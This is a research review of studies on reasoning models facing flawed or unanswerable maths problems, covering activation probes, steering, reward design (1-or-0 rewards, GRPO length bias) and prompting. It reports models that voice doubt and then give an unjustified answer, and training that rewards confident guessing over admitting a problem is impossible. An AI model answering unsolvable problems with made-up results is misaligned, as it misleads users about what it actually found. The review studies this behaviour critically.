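While a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers. Liu and colleagues used probes of the form

probability that the question is unanswerable = σ(θ · x)

Here x is a list of activations at one token, θ is a list of weights that the probe learns, and θ · x is the weighted sum. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, so that a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. They trained and used the probes as follows:

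1. They took 2,000 pairs of sound and flawed questions from SUM, whose flaws are mostly missing or vague information, and sampled activations at 1,000 tokens of the reasoning on each question.
2. They labelled every token by whether its question was flawed and trained one probe per layer.
3. They kept the layer whose probe did best on another 200 pairs.
4. For a new trace, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far and classified the question as unanswerable if the average was above 0.5.

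The accuracy of the probes rose steadily along the trace, and for most of the five models it ended above 0.8.

If the model increasingly recognized the flaw, that would explain this rise, but two other factors would also raise accuracy. Averaging over more tokens reduces noise, so accuracy should rise even if each token carries the same amount of information. The trace also comes to include more of the model's own remarks about the problem. If the model has just written that the information may be insufficient, a probe can detect that remark, but the probe then adds little to what a person could learn by reading the trace.

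Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, avoided both problems by taking the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen flawed problem a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For one of Liu and colleagues' models, the two studies compare like this:

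| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SUM | UMWP word problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, whole trace | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Kamiński and colleagues, before the first token | 0.871 | 0.948 |

The comparison is rough because Kamiński and colleagues trained a new probe for each collection, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs only on SUM. Still, most of the information the probes use appears to be present before the reasoning starts. This is easy to understand when a number is missing. It would be more surprising for a problem like Zaid's, whose flaw becomes apparent only during the calculation, but neither study reports separate results for such problems.

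### One probe for the truth and one for the verdict

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* tries to separate what a model has recognized from what it will say, using ReliableMath's mix of inconsistent and incomplete problems. A knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is really solvable, and a verbalization probe predicts whether the model's text treats it as solvable, as judged by another model.

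| Model | Knowledge probe, AUC | Verbalization probe, AUC | Angle between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 75° |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0.728 | 0.902 | 70° |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 62° |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (reasoning) | 0.872 | 0.937 | 60° |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 50° |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking (reasoning) | 0.851 | 0.929 | 52° |
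| Gemma-4-31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 68° |

The angles come from the published cosines, which range from 0.255 to 0.647. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Two probes that rely on the same information should have nearly the same direction, and two unrelated probes should be at about 90° to each other. These directions are therefore related but distinct. Kamiński and colleagues, using a slightly different measure, found angles of 14° to 29° between probes trained on different halves of the same data. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain angles of 50° or more.

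In the reasoning models, the knowledge probe performed above chance from the start of the trace and stayed roughly level. The verbalization probe started lower, overtook the knowledge probe partway through and peaked in the final reply. This suggests that information about solvability is available early, while the verdict forms gradually. It also supports the suspicion that averaging caused part of the rise that Liu and colleagues saw, since the two studies have one model in common.

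In the paper's comparison of prompts, allowing "unsolvable" as an answer to unsolvable problems changed only the verbalization probe's prediction in 19% to 35% of cases, and only the knowledge probe's in 7% to 18%. When the prompt also described the problem as very likely unsolvable, the ranges were 27% to 55% and 8% to 13%, respectively. The paper concludes that such prompts mainly change a model's output, not its recognition that a problem is unsolvable.

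The way the probes were trained partly guarantees this result. A problem's true label is the same under every prompt, so a knowledge probe trained on all the prompts together learns to ignore the prompt, whereas the verbalization probe learns from verdicts, which change with the prompt. We should also expect the verbalization probe to distinguish abstentions from made-up answers better than the knowledge probe does, as the paper reports, because every unsolvable problem has the same true label whatever the model replies.

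In one published example of an inconsistent problem, the task is to count the licence plates with two different letters and two different digits, but the two letters must also be the same. Llama-3.1-8B ignores the requirement that the letters differ, calculates 26 × 1 × 10 × 9 = 2,340, halves the result without justification and answers 1,170. The verbalization probe predicts "solved", while the knowledge probe predicts "unsolvable" with a score of +0.72.

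The paper presents this as a sign that the model recognises internally that the problem is impossible but doesn't say so, but the score is weak evidence. If the score is in log-odds, the usual scale for such probes, it corresponds to a 67% probability that the problem is unsolvable. In the training data, 81% of the examples came from unsolvable problems, so a probe that had learned nothing would give 81% every time. Unless the training corrected for this imbalance, the probe rated the licence-plate problem as less likely to be unsolvable than the average training example.

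#### English, French and Greek

*More Capable, Less Faithful*, by the same three researchers, translates ReliableMath into French and Greek. It compares the knowledge probe's prediction with the verdict in the model's text and calls the rate of agreement "faithfulness". For Gemma-4-31B on the unsolvable problems, agreement rose sharply when the prompt allowed "unsolvable" as an answer:

| Language | Standard prompt | "Unsolvable" allowed |
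| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.271 | 0.762 |
| French | 0.253 | 0.791 |
| Greek | 0.287 | 0.787 |

The increase was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B in English, from 0.400 to 0.510. None of the six models in this study was a reasoning model.

Agreement is hard to interpret on a set that contains only unsolvable problems. If the probe classified every problem as unsolvable, agreement would equal the abstention rate, and the table would show only that Gemma abstains more when the prompt permits it. The actual probe doesn't classify every problem that way, but the rise in abstention must still account for much of the change in agreement.

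The title refers to the finding that models with good multilingual training agreed with their probes slightly less in English, their strongest language. Across all prompts and problems, the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen3-4B, whose agreement was 0.691 in English and 0.728 in both French and Greek.

A single probe trained on all the available languages was never significantly worse than a separate probe for each, so the signal doesn't seem to depend heavily on the vocabulary of one language. A stricter test would be to train the probe on English alone and apply it to Greek.

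### Flaws or traces of editing?

Editing a sound problem to make it flawed can leave signs unrelated to solvability, such as an unusually short text or an awkward added sentence. A probe trained on the true labels will use such signs if they help predict those labels.

Outside mathematics, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examined SelfAware, a set of general questions whose answerable and unanswerable items come from different sources. A classifier that only counted the words in each question reached an AUC of 0.87, so a probe's AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on that set is weak evidence that the model recognizes which questions are unanswerable.

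Kamiński and colleagues ran the same kind of check on mathematics. On SUM, where the sound and flawed versions of a question differ very little, a classifier using only word counts had an AUC of 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because it was trained on the near-identical partner of a test question and gave the question its partner's label, which is always wrong. When they shuffled the labels before training, their probes performed at chance, which rules out an error in the procedure that would make any labels look predictable.

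Their probes trained on SUM also worked on UMWP, and vice versa, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.97 in six models. Different people built the two collections in different ways, so a single style of editing is unlikely to explain the result. The collections could still share a subtler sign. For example, a sentence with its number removed often reads oddly, and a language model's activations might reflect this oddness without any judgement about whether the problem has an answer.

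The closest evidence on impossible problems comes from *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026). They paired sound mathematical and programming questions with versions that break a formal rule, such as a request for cot(−540°), which is undefined. Before the models wrote any text, a single direction in the activations separated the two kinds of question with an average AUC of 0.939 across 11 models.

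Du and Hu also tested whether the direction just tracks a question's difficulty or length. It separated impossible questions from sound ones with an AUC of 0.96 but hard questions from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61, so it doesn't just measure difficulty. On GSM8K problems chosen so that length didn't indicate which were impossible, the AUC fell to 0.799 but stayed well above chance.

A request for cot(−540°) is still very different from the Zaid problem, because the cotangent request's flaw is in a single expression and may resemble textbook examples of undefined values.

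| Study | Flaws | Checks on the probe | Inconsistent problems reported separately? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Mixed, mostly incomplete | A second collection | No |
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | Inconsistent and incomplete | Held-out problems, steering | No |
| *More Capable, Less Faithful* | Inconsistent and incomplete | Three languages | No |
| Kamiński and colleagues | Mixed, mostly incomplete in mathematics | Shuffled labels, word counts, other collections | No |
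| Du and Hu | Impossible formal questions | Length, difficulty, steering with random directions | All are impossible, but they are not word problems |

Splitting these studies' results afterwards would also require better labels. *More Capable, Less Faithful* gives an example of a contradictory problem in which a town has 1,000 residents and "each of the 900 residents" owns a bag of candy. The task is to find how many residents own all four listed items. If 900 of the 1,000 residents own candy, both 72 and 73 fit the numbers, so the problem is incomplete. The paper calls it both contradictory and underdetermined.

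### Does the signal affect the answer?

Even a probe that detects the flaw itself may be using information that doesn't affect the model's reply. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes, and observing whether its behaviour changes.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, strongly steering Qwen3-4B-Instruct towards abstention at every token raised its abstention rate on sound problems from 1% to roughly 60–80% when the steering used the verbalization direction, alone or combined with the knowledge direction. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable increased abstention on unsolvable problems and kept it low on sound ones. This also worked for Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

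Steering did not measurably change the abstention rates of Gemma-4-31B or Llama-3.1-8B at any strength, although it moved their activations in the intended direction. The paper concludes that the directions play no causal role in abstention for these two models. This weakens the interpretation of the licence-plate example, which comes from Llama-3.1-8B, and of the large change in Gemma's agreement rate. The paper reports no steering results for reasoning models.

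Du and Hu compared their direction with random ones of the same strength to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. With Mistral-7B, adding the direction made the model treat sound mathematics questions as invalid 33 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model stop objecting to impossible questions 38 points more often. The effects were less consistent in the other three models, and on mathematics questions, neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked with Qwen3-14B.

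They describe the problem as a "routing failure", meaning that the information is present but does not reach whatever produces abstention. Part of their argument is that the direction for impossible questions is almost at right angles to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. That is not very surprising, since refusing to help with a crime has little in common with noticing an undefined value. A better comparison is with the direction that separates the model's replies that mention the flaw in an impossible question from those that ignore it. Its average cosine with the direction for impossibility was 0.40, an angle of about 66°, so the two overlap only partly.

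If a probe detects flaws that a model firmly recognizes but fails to act on, stopping the model whenever the probe detects a flaw should help. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a probe trained on 2,000 examples. Abstention accuracy was 0.792 with the probe and 0.794 without it, and the rate of unnecessary abstention with the probe was 0.333. The prompt already told the model to stop if information was missing, which left less room for improvement.

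### What "knowing" means in these studies

Liu and colleagues conclude that models "err knowingly". Du and Hu make a narrower claim. They use "the model knows" to mean only that a simple classifier can find the signal before the model starts writing, and they state that the model might not use it. The two studies based on ReliableMath treat the true label as a stand-in for what the model believes.

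A probe trained on true labels is a questionable measure of what a model believes. It picks up whatever in the activations correlates with the right answer, even if the model has never combined that information to judge whether the problem is solvable. To measure belief, researchers could ask the model a neutral question about whether each problem is solvable and train a probe on its answers, right or wrong. If the model mistook a flawed problem for a sound one, that probe should classify the problem as solvable.

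Someone who knows, in the ordinary sense, that a problem is impossible can usually say so without a leading question and will take it into account. Some models meet the first condition. Fan and colleagues found that R1 expressed doubts early in nearly all of its traces on incomplete problems, without being asked to look for a flaw. These written doubts are more direct evidence of recognition than a probe's results, at least when they clearly identify what is wrong.

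For inconsistent word problems, the best evidence of this kind is still a handful of published traces. In the yarn problem, R1 writes that the two statements about Mariah contradict each other and then answers 364. "Err knowingly" is a fair description of that trace, but it less clearly describes a model that answers −$200 without comment, even if a probe could detect that the problem is flawed.

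## How training favours long search and a final answer

Some models write early on that a problem cannot be solved and then answer it anyway. Several researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning that awards 1 point for matching the answer key and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, a response that the problem cannot be solved scores 0, the same as a wrong number, while a guessed number might match the key.

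### What a 1-or-0 reward pays for

Suppose a guess has probability p of matching the key. Its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining always earns 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being marked right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a main reason models make things up is that training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams do for students who don't know the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that the best strategy under right-or-wrong marking is never to abstain.

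Guessing has the higher average score even when a problem is very likely to be flawed. If there is a 90% chance that the problem is flawed, and the model would solve a sound version 30% of the time, answering still scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 points on average. This rule therefore favours traces that express strong doubt and then give a number.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess is worth p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if

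p > k / (1 + k)

Answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong when k = 1, or more than 75% likely to be right when k = 3. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of existing tests to change their scoring. They think separate tests for hallucination would help less, because the existing ones dominate the leaderboards.

Suppose a model has a 0.05 chance of giving the answer that earns one point, and searching for another 5,000 tokens would raise that chance to 0.08. With no penalty for tokens, the extra search raises the expected reward by 0.03 points. A penalty would discourage the search only if it exceeded 0.006 points per 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with no such penalty, only a limit on total length. Fan and colleagues suspect that weak limits on length during reinforcement learning are the main cause of the long traces on incomplete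 problems, but they did not test this by training models with and without a token penalty.

Training pushes a model in the same direction, even though the model doesn't do these sums as it writes. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, 10 give a wrong number and 2 abstain, the abstentions get the same advantage as the wrong numbers, about −0.6. This is reasonable for a sound problem, where abstaining is a mistake. But if all the training problems are sound, training never includes a case where abstaining is right.

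Training may discourage models from acting on doubts about the problem in the same way. To take invented figures, if 1% of the training problems were flawed, and a model suspected a flaw in all of those and in 5% of the sound ones, about 83% of its suspicions would be false. A trace that continues past the doubt can often still earn the point, so training on mostly sound problems should favour continuing despite doubts. This would explain why R1 expresses doubt about nearly every incomplete problem but seldom acts on it, though the explanation is untested.

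### Averaging over length

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. GRPO may lengthen wrong answers for a more technical reason. It averages the training signal over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. Leaving out some details, this means that

signal per token = advantage of the response / number of tokens in the response

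Suppose two wrong attempts each have an advantage of −1. Each token gets −0.001 in a 1,000-token attempt and −0.0001 in a 10,000-token attempt, so training discourages the longer attempt's tokens a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, training encourages the tokens of shorter ones more strongly.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias. They argue that the averaging may explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's traces, which many people took as a sign of developing reasoning skill. They found the same averaging in several popular open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect it was carried over from the first stage of training, where all text comes in blocks of one fixed length.

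Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and by the group's standard deviation. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer without reducing reasoning performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without getting more accurate.

Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone, as the explanation predicts. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set makes responses longer because it produces more wrong attempts. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) says that right and wrong attempts roughly balance within each step of GRPO, so the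 bias has little effect there. It found a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that weighs whole responses instead of single tokens, and proposes a correction.

The only direct measurement on grade-school problems comes from *R²PO* (2026), which compared a model's responses to 100 GSM8K problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, and the average right answer stayed at 212. This was early in training, so the difference might have grown later, but 14 tokens is far fewer than the thousands that R1 adds when a number is missing. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), switching to the corrected algorithm did not change the performance trends, but that experiment examined what models learn from right and wrong attempts, not the length of their answers.

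None of these studies used flawed problems, and the bias can't act directly on most such problems. When no attempt can match the answer key, every advantage is 0 regardless of length, so an accuracy reward trains the model neither to search nor to stop. *EFRame* (2025) points out that any secondary reward, such as one for brevity, then determines the advantages. If length averaging contributes to the long traces on impossible problems, the model must learn to write long traces on hard problems that it sometimes solves, then carry the habit over to impossible ones.

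The habit also begins before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

Developers may have good reason to keep such phrases in their training data anyway. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which reflection rarely changed a model's final answer, but training on reflective traces made its first attempt more accurate. A developer who selects data for accuracy could therefore end up with a model that reflects a lot, with little effect on its final answers.

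### Flawed problems that have an answer key

Training could directly reward the search for typos if some training problems are flawed but still have a reference answer. Suppose a textbook misprints Zaid's donation as three quarters instead of one quarter, and the answer key still lists $800. An attempt that answers −$200 scores 0, and so does one that explains why the problem is impossible. An attempt that guesses the intended fraction and answers $800 scores 1, whether or not it mentions the change.

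GRPO gives such a lucky repair a lot of weight. If 1 attempt in 16 finds it, that attempt's advantage is about +3.9, compared with +1.7 for each right attempt when 4 in 16 are right. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the difference is smaller, with advantages of 0.94 and 0.75.

What training rewards depends on where the key came from:

| Problem | Key | What earns the point |
| --- | --- | --- |
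| Donation misprinted as three quarters | $800 | Guessing the intended fraction |
| Donation changed to three quarters by a program, which recalculates the answer | −$200 | Doing the arithmetic and ignoring the impossible result |
| Donation of one quarter, as intended | $700, by mistake | Guessing the mistake in the key |

The problem in the last row is sound and has one answer, $800, but the answer key is wrong. A model trained on it learns to depart from its own correct calculation. The first row, which contains a misprint, trains the model to depart from the text instead, and is the only row that rewards looking for typos.

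*RePro* separates these errors in its audit of three automatic methods for rewriting GSM8K and MATH problems. It calls an inconsistent problem "infeasible". The percentages below are differences between the published rates, assuming that only clear problems can be feasible and only feasible problems can have a correct answer key.

| Method and source | Unclear or incomplete | Inconsistent | Sound, but wrong key |
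| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-Dataset, GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| ITD, GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| VarBench, GSM8K | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Auto-Dataset, MATH | 1.6 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| ITD, MATH | 1.7 | 0.4 | 16.7 |
| VarBench, MATH | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

Wrong keys outnumber inconsistent problems in every row, usually by a wide margin. The figures in the last column may be somewhat too high, since *RePro* relies partly on formal proofs to confirm an answer and its software can't prove everything. VarBench produces the most inconsistent problems. It puts new numbers into a template and calculates the answer with a program, so its inconsistent problems probably resemble the second row of the Zaid table, with an impossible number as the key.

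Problems written by people have similar errors. *RePro* cites an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. The audit found that over 92% of the mathematics problems were valid, but only 59.6% of the answers were. Strohmaier and colleagues found flawed problems in SVAMP, a much easier set, and these also come with reference answers.

These audits covered only test sets. Developers also train on problems that people or models wrote in similar ways, so some training problems are very likely flawed too, but the audits don't show how many, or how often their answer keys contain the intended answer. Flawed training data is therefore only a plausible cause of typo-hunting. Someone could test this by removing the flawed problems from a training set, retraining the model and counting how often words such as "typo" appear in its traces.

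### Experiments on training and abstention

The effect of the reward on abstention is better tested. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems and measured how often each refused flawed problems before and after training. Every question included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that response never earned a reward on the original training problems.

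Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO, and refusals fell in all of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the flawed word problems in UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. The other three ended at 0% or 1%, though some had started with low rates. Comparing a model with its own earlier version gives better evidence about training than comparing two released models. The use of PPO also shows that the fall doesn't depend on GRPO. Most of the flawed problems were missing information.

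*AbstentionBench* tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. On questions with missing context, however, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model learned from written examples of good replies. *AbstentionBench* suggests that those examples included few such questions. If so, a model can become less likely to abstain without any 1-or-0 reward.

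The 24% average drop that *AbstentionBench* reports for reasoning training comes from two models, s1.1-32B and a version of Llama distilled from R1. Both learned to reason by imitating traces, so the drop also doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Each model was worse at abstaining than the instruction-tuned model it was built from, including on GSM8K problems made incomplete by removing everything before the final question. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention rate didn't improve on these GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. *AbstentionBench* hypothesises that this happens because rewards favour definite, confident answers.

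#### Fifty examples from R1

A model can pick up this habit from a small number of another model's responses. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, on 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. They then tested it on GSM8K problems, both sound ones and ones with a number missing. Its responses became much longer on both kinds, and it abstained less often. It also wrote more on the incomplete problems than on the sound ones, which it hadn't done before.

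R1 seldom abstained on these formulas and wrote 4,757 tokens on average, so nearly all of the 50 examples were probably long traces that ended in an unjustified answer, which made them unusually bad examples to imitate. The experiment shows that a model can learn this behaviour from formulas and apply it to word problems. A useful control would be to train the same model on 50 of R1's responses to sound problems. If abstention fell just as far, the cause would be R1's general style rather than its handling of missing information. The experiment doesn't explain how R1 itself acquired the habit, because R1 was the teacher.

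#### A result that points the other way

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* trained models on sound problems alone as part of a larger experiment. Its flawed problems are all inconsistent. Most are puzzles, such as a maze with no way out or a set of numbers that can't make 24, and the rest are contradictory versions of AIME competition problems. These are the percentages of unsolvable problems that each model detected before and after training on sound problems only:

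| Model | All, before | All, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B, distilled | 34.6 | 4.1 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8 | 62.6 | 14.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.7 | 68.8 | 21.2 | 24.4 |

Detection of unsolvable problems fell sharply in Llama, as Shi and colleagues would expect, but rose in both Qwen models. So training on solvable problems doesn't always make a model worse at detecting unsolvable ones. The paper itself states that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without examples of them, which is hard to reconcile with the Qwen results.

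Puzzles may explain much of the rise in detection. To show that four numbers can't make 24, a solver has to try all the combinations, and practice on solvable puzzles should make a model better at that. Qwen3-4B's detection rate on this puzzle rose from 17% to 92%. The gains on the AIME problems were much smaller. The training also seems to have kept a small reward for admitting that a problem was too hard, which Shi and colleagues' basic training lacked.

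Other studies disagree in a similar way. Hu and colleagues describe one in which reinforcement learning reduced hallucination when it followed training on written examples, and another in which the same sequence often increased it. The effect probably depends on the starting model and the training data. No one has run Shi and colleagues' before-and-after comparison separately on arithmetic word problems with contradictory numbers.

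### Training on problems that have no answer

If models stop abstaining because abstention never pays, it should help to include problems where it does. Shi and colleagues built SUM for this purpose. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote competition problems to make them unanswerable, and a model in training earned 1 point for "I don't know" on these problems and 0 for any other answer. Replacing 10% of the training problems with SUM problems had the following effect (all figures are percentages):

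| Model | UMWP refusals, without SUM | UMWP refusals, with SUM | GSM8K accuracy, without SUM | GSM8K accuracy, with SUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 80 | 80 |

This is strong evidence that the reward matters, since the same training method gave opposite results once refusal could earn a point. The smallest model refused often only when SUM problems made up at least 30% of its training problems, and a share of 1% had little effect on any of the models. Larger shares lowered accuracy on sound problems. With half the training problems unanswerable, average accuracy on sound problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

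Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Part of their evidence is that the models also refused many more unanswerable factual questions, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refusing 99%. But the factual test contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The modest losses on GSM8K are better evidence that the models refused selectively, at least in mathematics.

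The paper illustrates how little the reward checks with a problem about consecutive positive integers on a blackboard. One integer is erased, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original problem the integers start at 1, which gives the answer 7. Without that condition, the model trained only on sound problems assumes there were 18 numbers and answers 37. The model trained with SUM answers "I don't know", because more than one set of integers fits.

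In fact, exactly four sets fit:

| Numbers on the board | Erased number |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 |

The problem is incomplete, so the refusal is right, but the stated reason is false. A refusal with a false reason gets the same reward as one with a true reason, because the program only checks for the words "I don't know" in the final answer. Some of the labels are also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and found that 87% were properly unanswerable, so perhaps one in eight of the SUM problems trained the models to refuse when they shouldn't.

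#### Rewards for finding contradictions

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* applied a similar idea to inconsistent problems. Its method, UnsolvableRL, gives the model 1 point for correctly answering a sound problem or for labelling an impossible one "unsolvable". It deducts half a point for calling a sound problem unsolvable. The model can also label a problem as too hard, which adds points if most of its attempts at the problem fail and deducts them if most succeed.

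The penalty is there to prevent the opposite failure, a model that rejects everything. Suppose a model solves a share s of the sound problems it attempts and loses c points for a false rejection. Attempting the problem pays only if the chance that it is unsolvable is below

(s + c) / (1 + s + c)

For a weak model with s = 0.1 and no penalty, this threshold is 9%, so a slight suspicion that a problem is unsolvable would justify rejecting it. With c = 0.5, the threshold rises to 37.5%. But the penalty works only if training also includes unsolvable problems. When the researchers used it with sound problems alone, Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate fell to 4.2%, because rejecting a problem could then only lose points.

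With both parts in place, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on sound problems from 43.4% to 69.4%. Those averages count each type of puzzle as much as all the mathematics. On the AIME problems alone, the picture is less impressive:

| Model | Sound AIME problems solved | Contradictory AIME problems detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 85.0% | 40.3% |
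| GPT-5.1, low effort | 61.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after UnsolvableRL | 69.6% | 40.4% |

The test had only 47 contradictory problems, so small differences in score mean little. Still, training with only 32 contradictory mathematics problems in the training set brought a small model level with much larger ones, though the small model missed more than half of the contradictory problems in the test. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the sound problems but missed almost four fifths of the contradictory ones.

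The contradictions can be hard to see. One published problem asks for the greatest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. That number is 5694. The problem also requires N and the sum 5 + 694 to leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but the remainders are 3 and 6. As in the Zaid problem, a solver meets the flaw only after doing the main calculation correctly, and can easily blame the calculation instead.

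#### Training on good replies

Ma and colleagues trained two small models without reinforcement learning. They wrote replies that point out a problem's flaw in a few concise steps and trained the models to imitate them. The problems came from their own collection, in which most problems are inconsistent. On problems held back from training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for recognizing flaws rose from 41.1 to 49.0 out of 100, and Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 34.9 to 46.3. Accuracy on sound problems fell by 0.3 points in the larger model and by 3.4 points in the smaller one.

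These gains are far smaller than those from SUM or UnsolvableRL, but the scores measure different things. Shi and colleagues count any "I don't know", and UnsolvableRL counts a label, while Ma and colleagues give full marks only for a coherent explanation and a valid fix. Under either reinforcement-learning scheme, a reply to the flawed problem that explains why Zaid can't give away $700 and then offers $800 for a donation of one quarter would get no reward, just like a bare "$800". To reward flagged repair, the scoring program would have to check the explanation as well as the final answer, probably with another language model.

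## Experiments with prompts, early stopping and outside checks

Retraining requires access to a model's weights. Easier remedies leave the model unchanged and instead change its instructions, cut its reasoning short or check the problem with separate software. Trying them also tests explanations of the model's behaviour. If a model doesn't report a flaw because it can't find one, adding a sentence to the prompt should make little difference. If it fails because it searches for too long, stopping it early should be enough.

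### Asking the model to be critical

Ma and colleagues tested two small models with the added instruction "Please solve these problems with criticism" on their flawed problems, most of which are inconsistent, and on the sound originals. The scores for flawed problems include partial credit.

| Model | Flawed, ordinary prompt | Flawed, critical prompt | Sound, ordinary prompt | Sound, critical prompt |
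| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 63.1 | 69.5 | 92.0 | 89.9 |

The instruction teaches the model no mathematics and doesn't point to the flaw, so Qwen2.5-7B was probably able to find many flaws that it didn't report under the ordinary prompt. Its gain of 23 points is about three times its gain from training on good replies. With the instruction, it also outscored the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which got 59.7 without it.

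Some of the gain may come from better explanations of flaws that the model had already mentioned vaguely, which earned only half marks.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, tried a longer version of the instruction on 12 reasoning models. It asks the model to highlight the issues if a problem is unreasonable. Their flawed problems are mostly incomplete, and they counted abstentions:

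| Test set | Abstention, no added instruction | Abstention, critical prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-MC (based on GSM8K) | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| MiP (missing premises) | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (mathematics exam questions) | 0.5% | 15.5% |

The instruction made almost no difference on three of the four sets. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement, since Ma and colleagues reward a model for repairing a problem if it flags the repair, which may not count as abstaining. The type of model probably matters too. The reasoning model in Ma and colleagues' study gained only 6 points, so the large improvement comes from a single model without reasoning training.

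### Hinting ever more strongly at a flaw

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* compares four prompts on ReliableMath, which mixes inconsistent and incomplete problems:

| Prompt | What it tells the model | Tried on solvable problems? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Solve the problem step by step | Yes |
| Aware | "Unsolvable" is an allowed answer | Yes |
| Biased | The problem is very likely unsolvable | Yes |
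| Conditioned | It is very likely unsolvable because of a contradiction, or because information is missing | No |

All seven models abstained more often on unsolvable problems as the hints got stronger. False abstentions stayed low under the three prompts that the researchers tried on solvable problems.

The models still missed many of the flaws. Across all prompts, they called the problem unsolvable in 23% to 46% of the probe training examples, depending on the model, while about 81% of the examples came from unsolvable problems. Even if every such verdict was correct, the models recognized only about 28% to 57% of the unsolvable examples.

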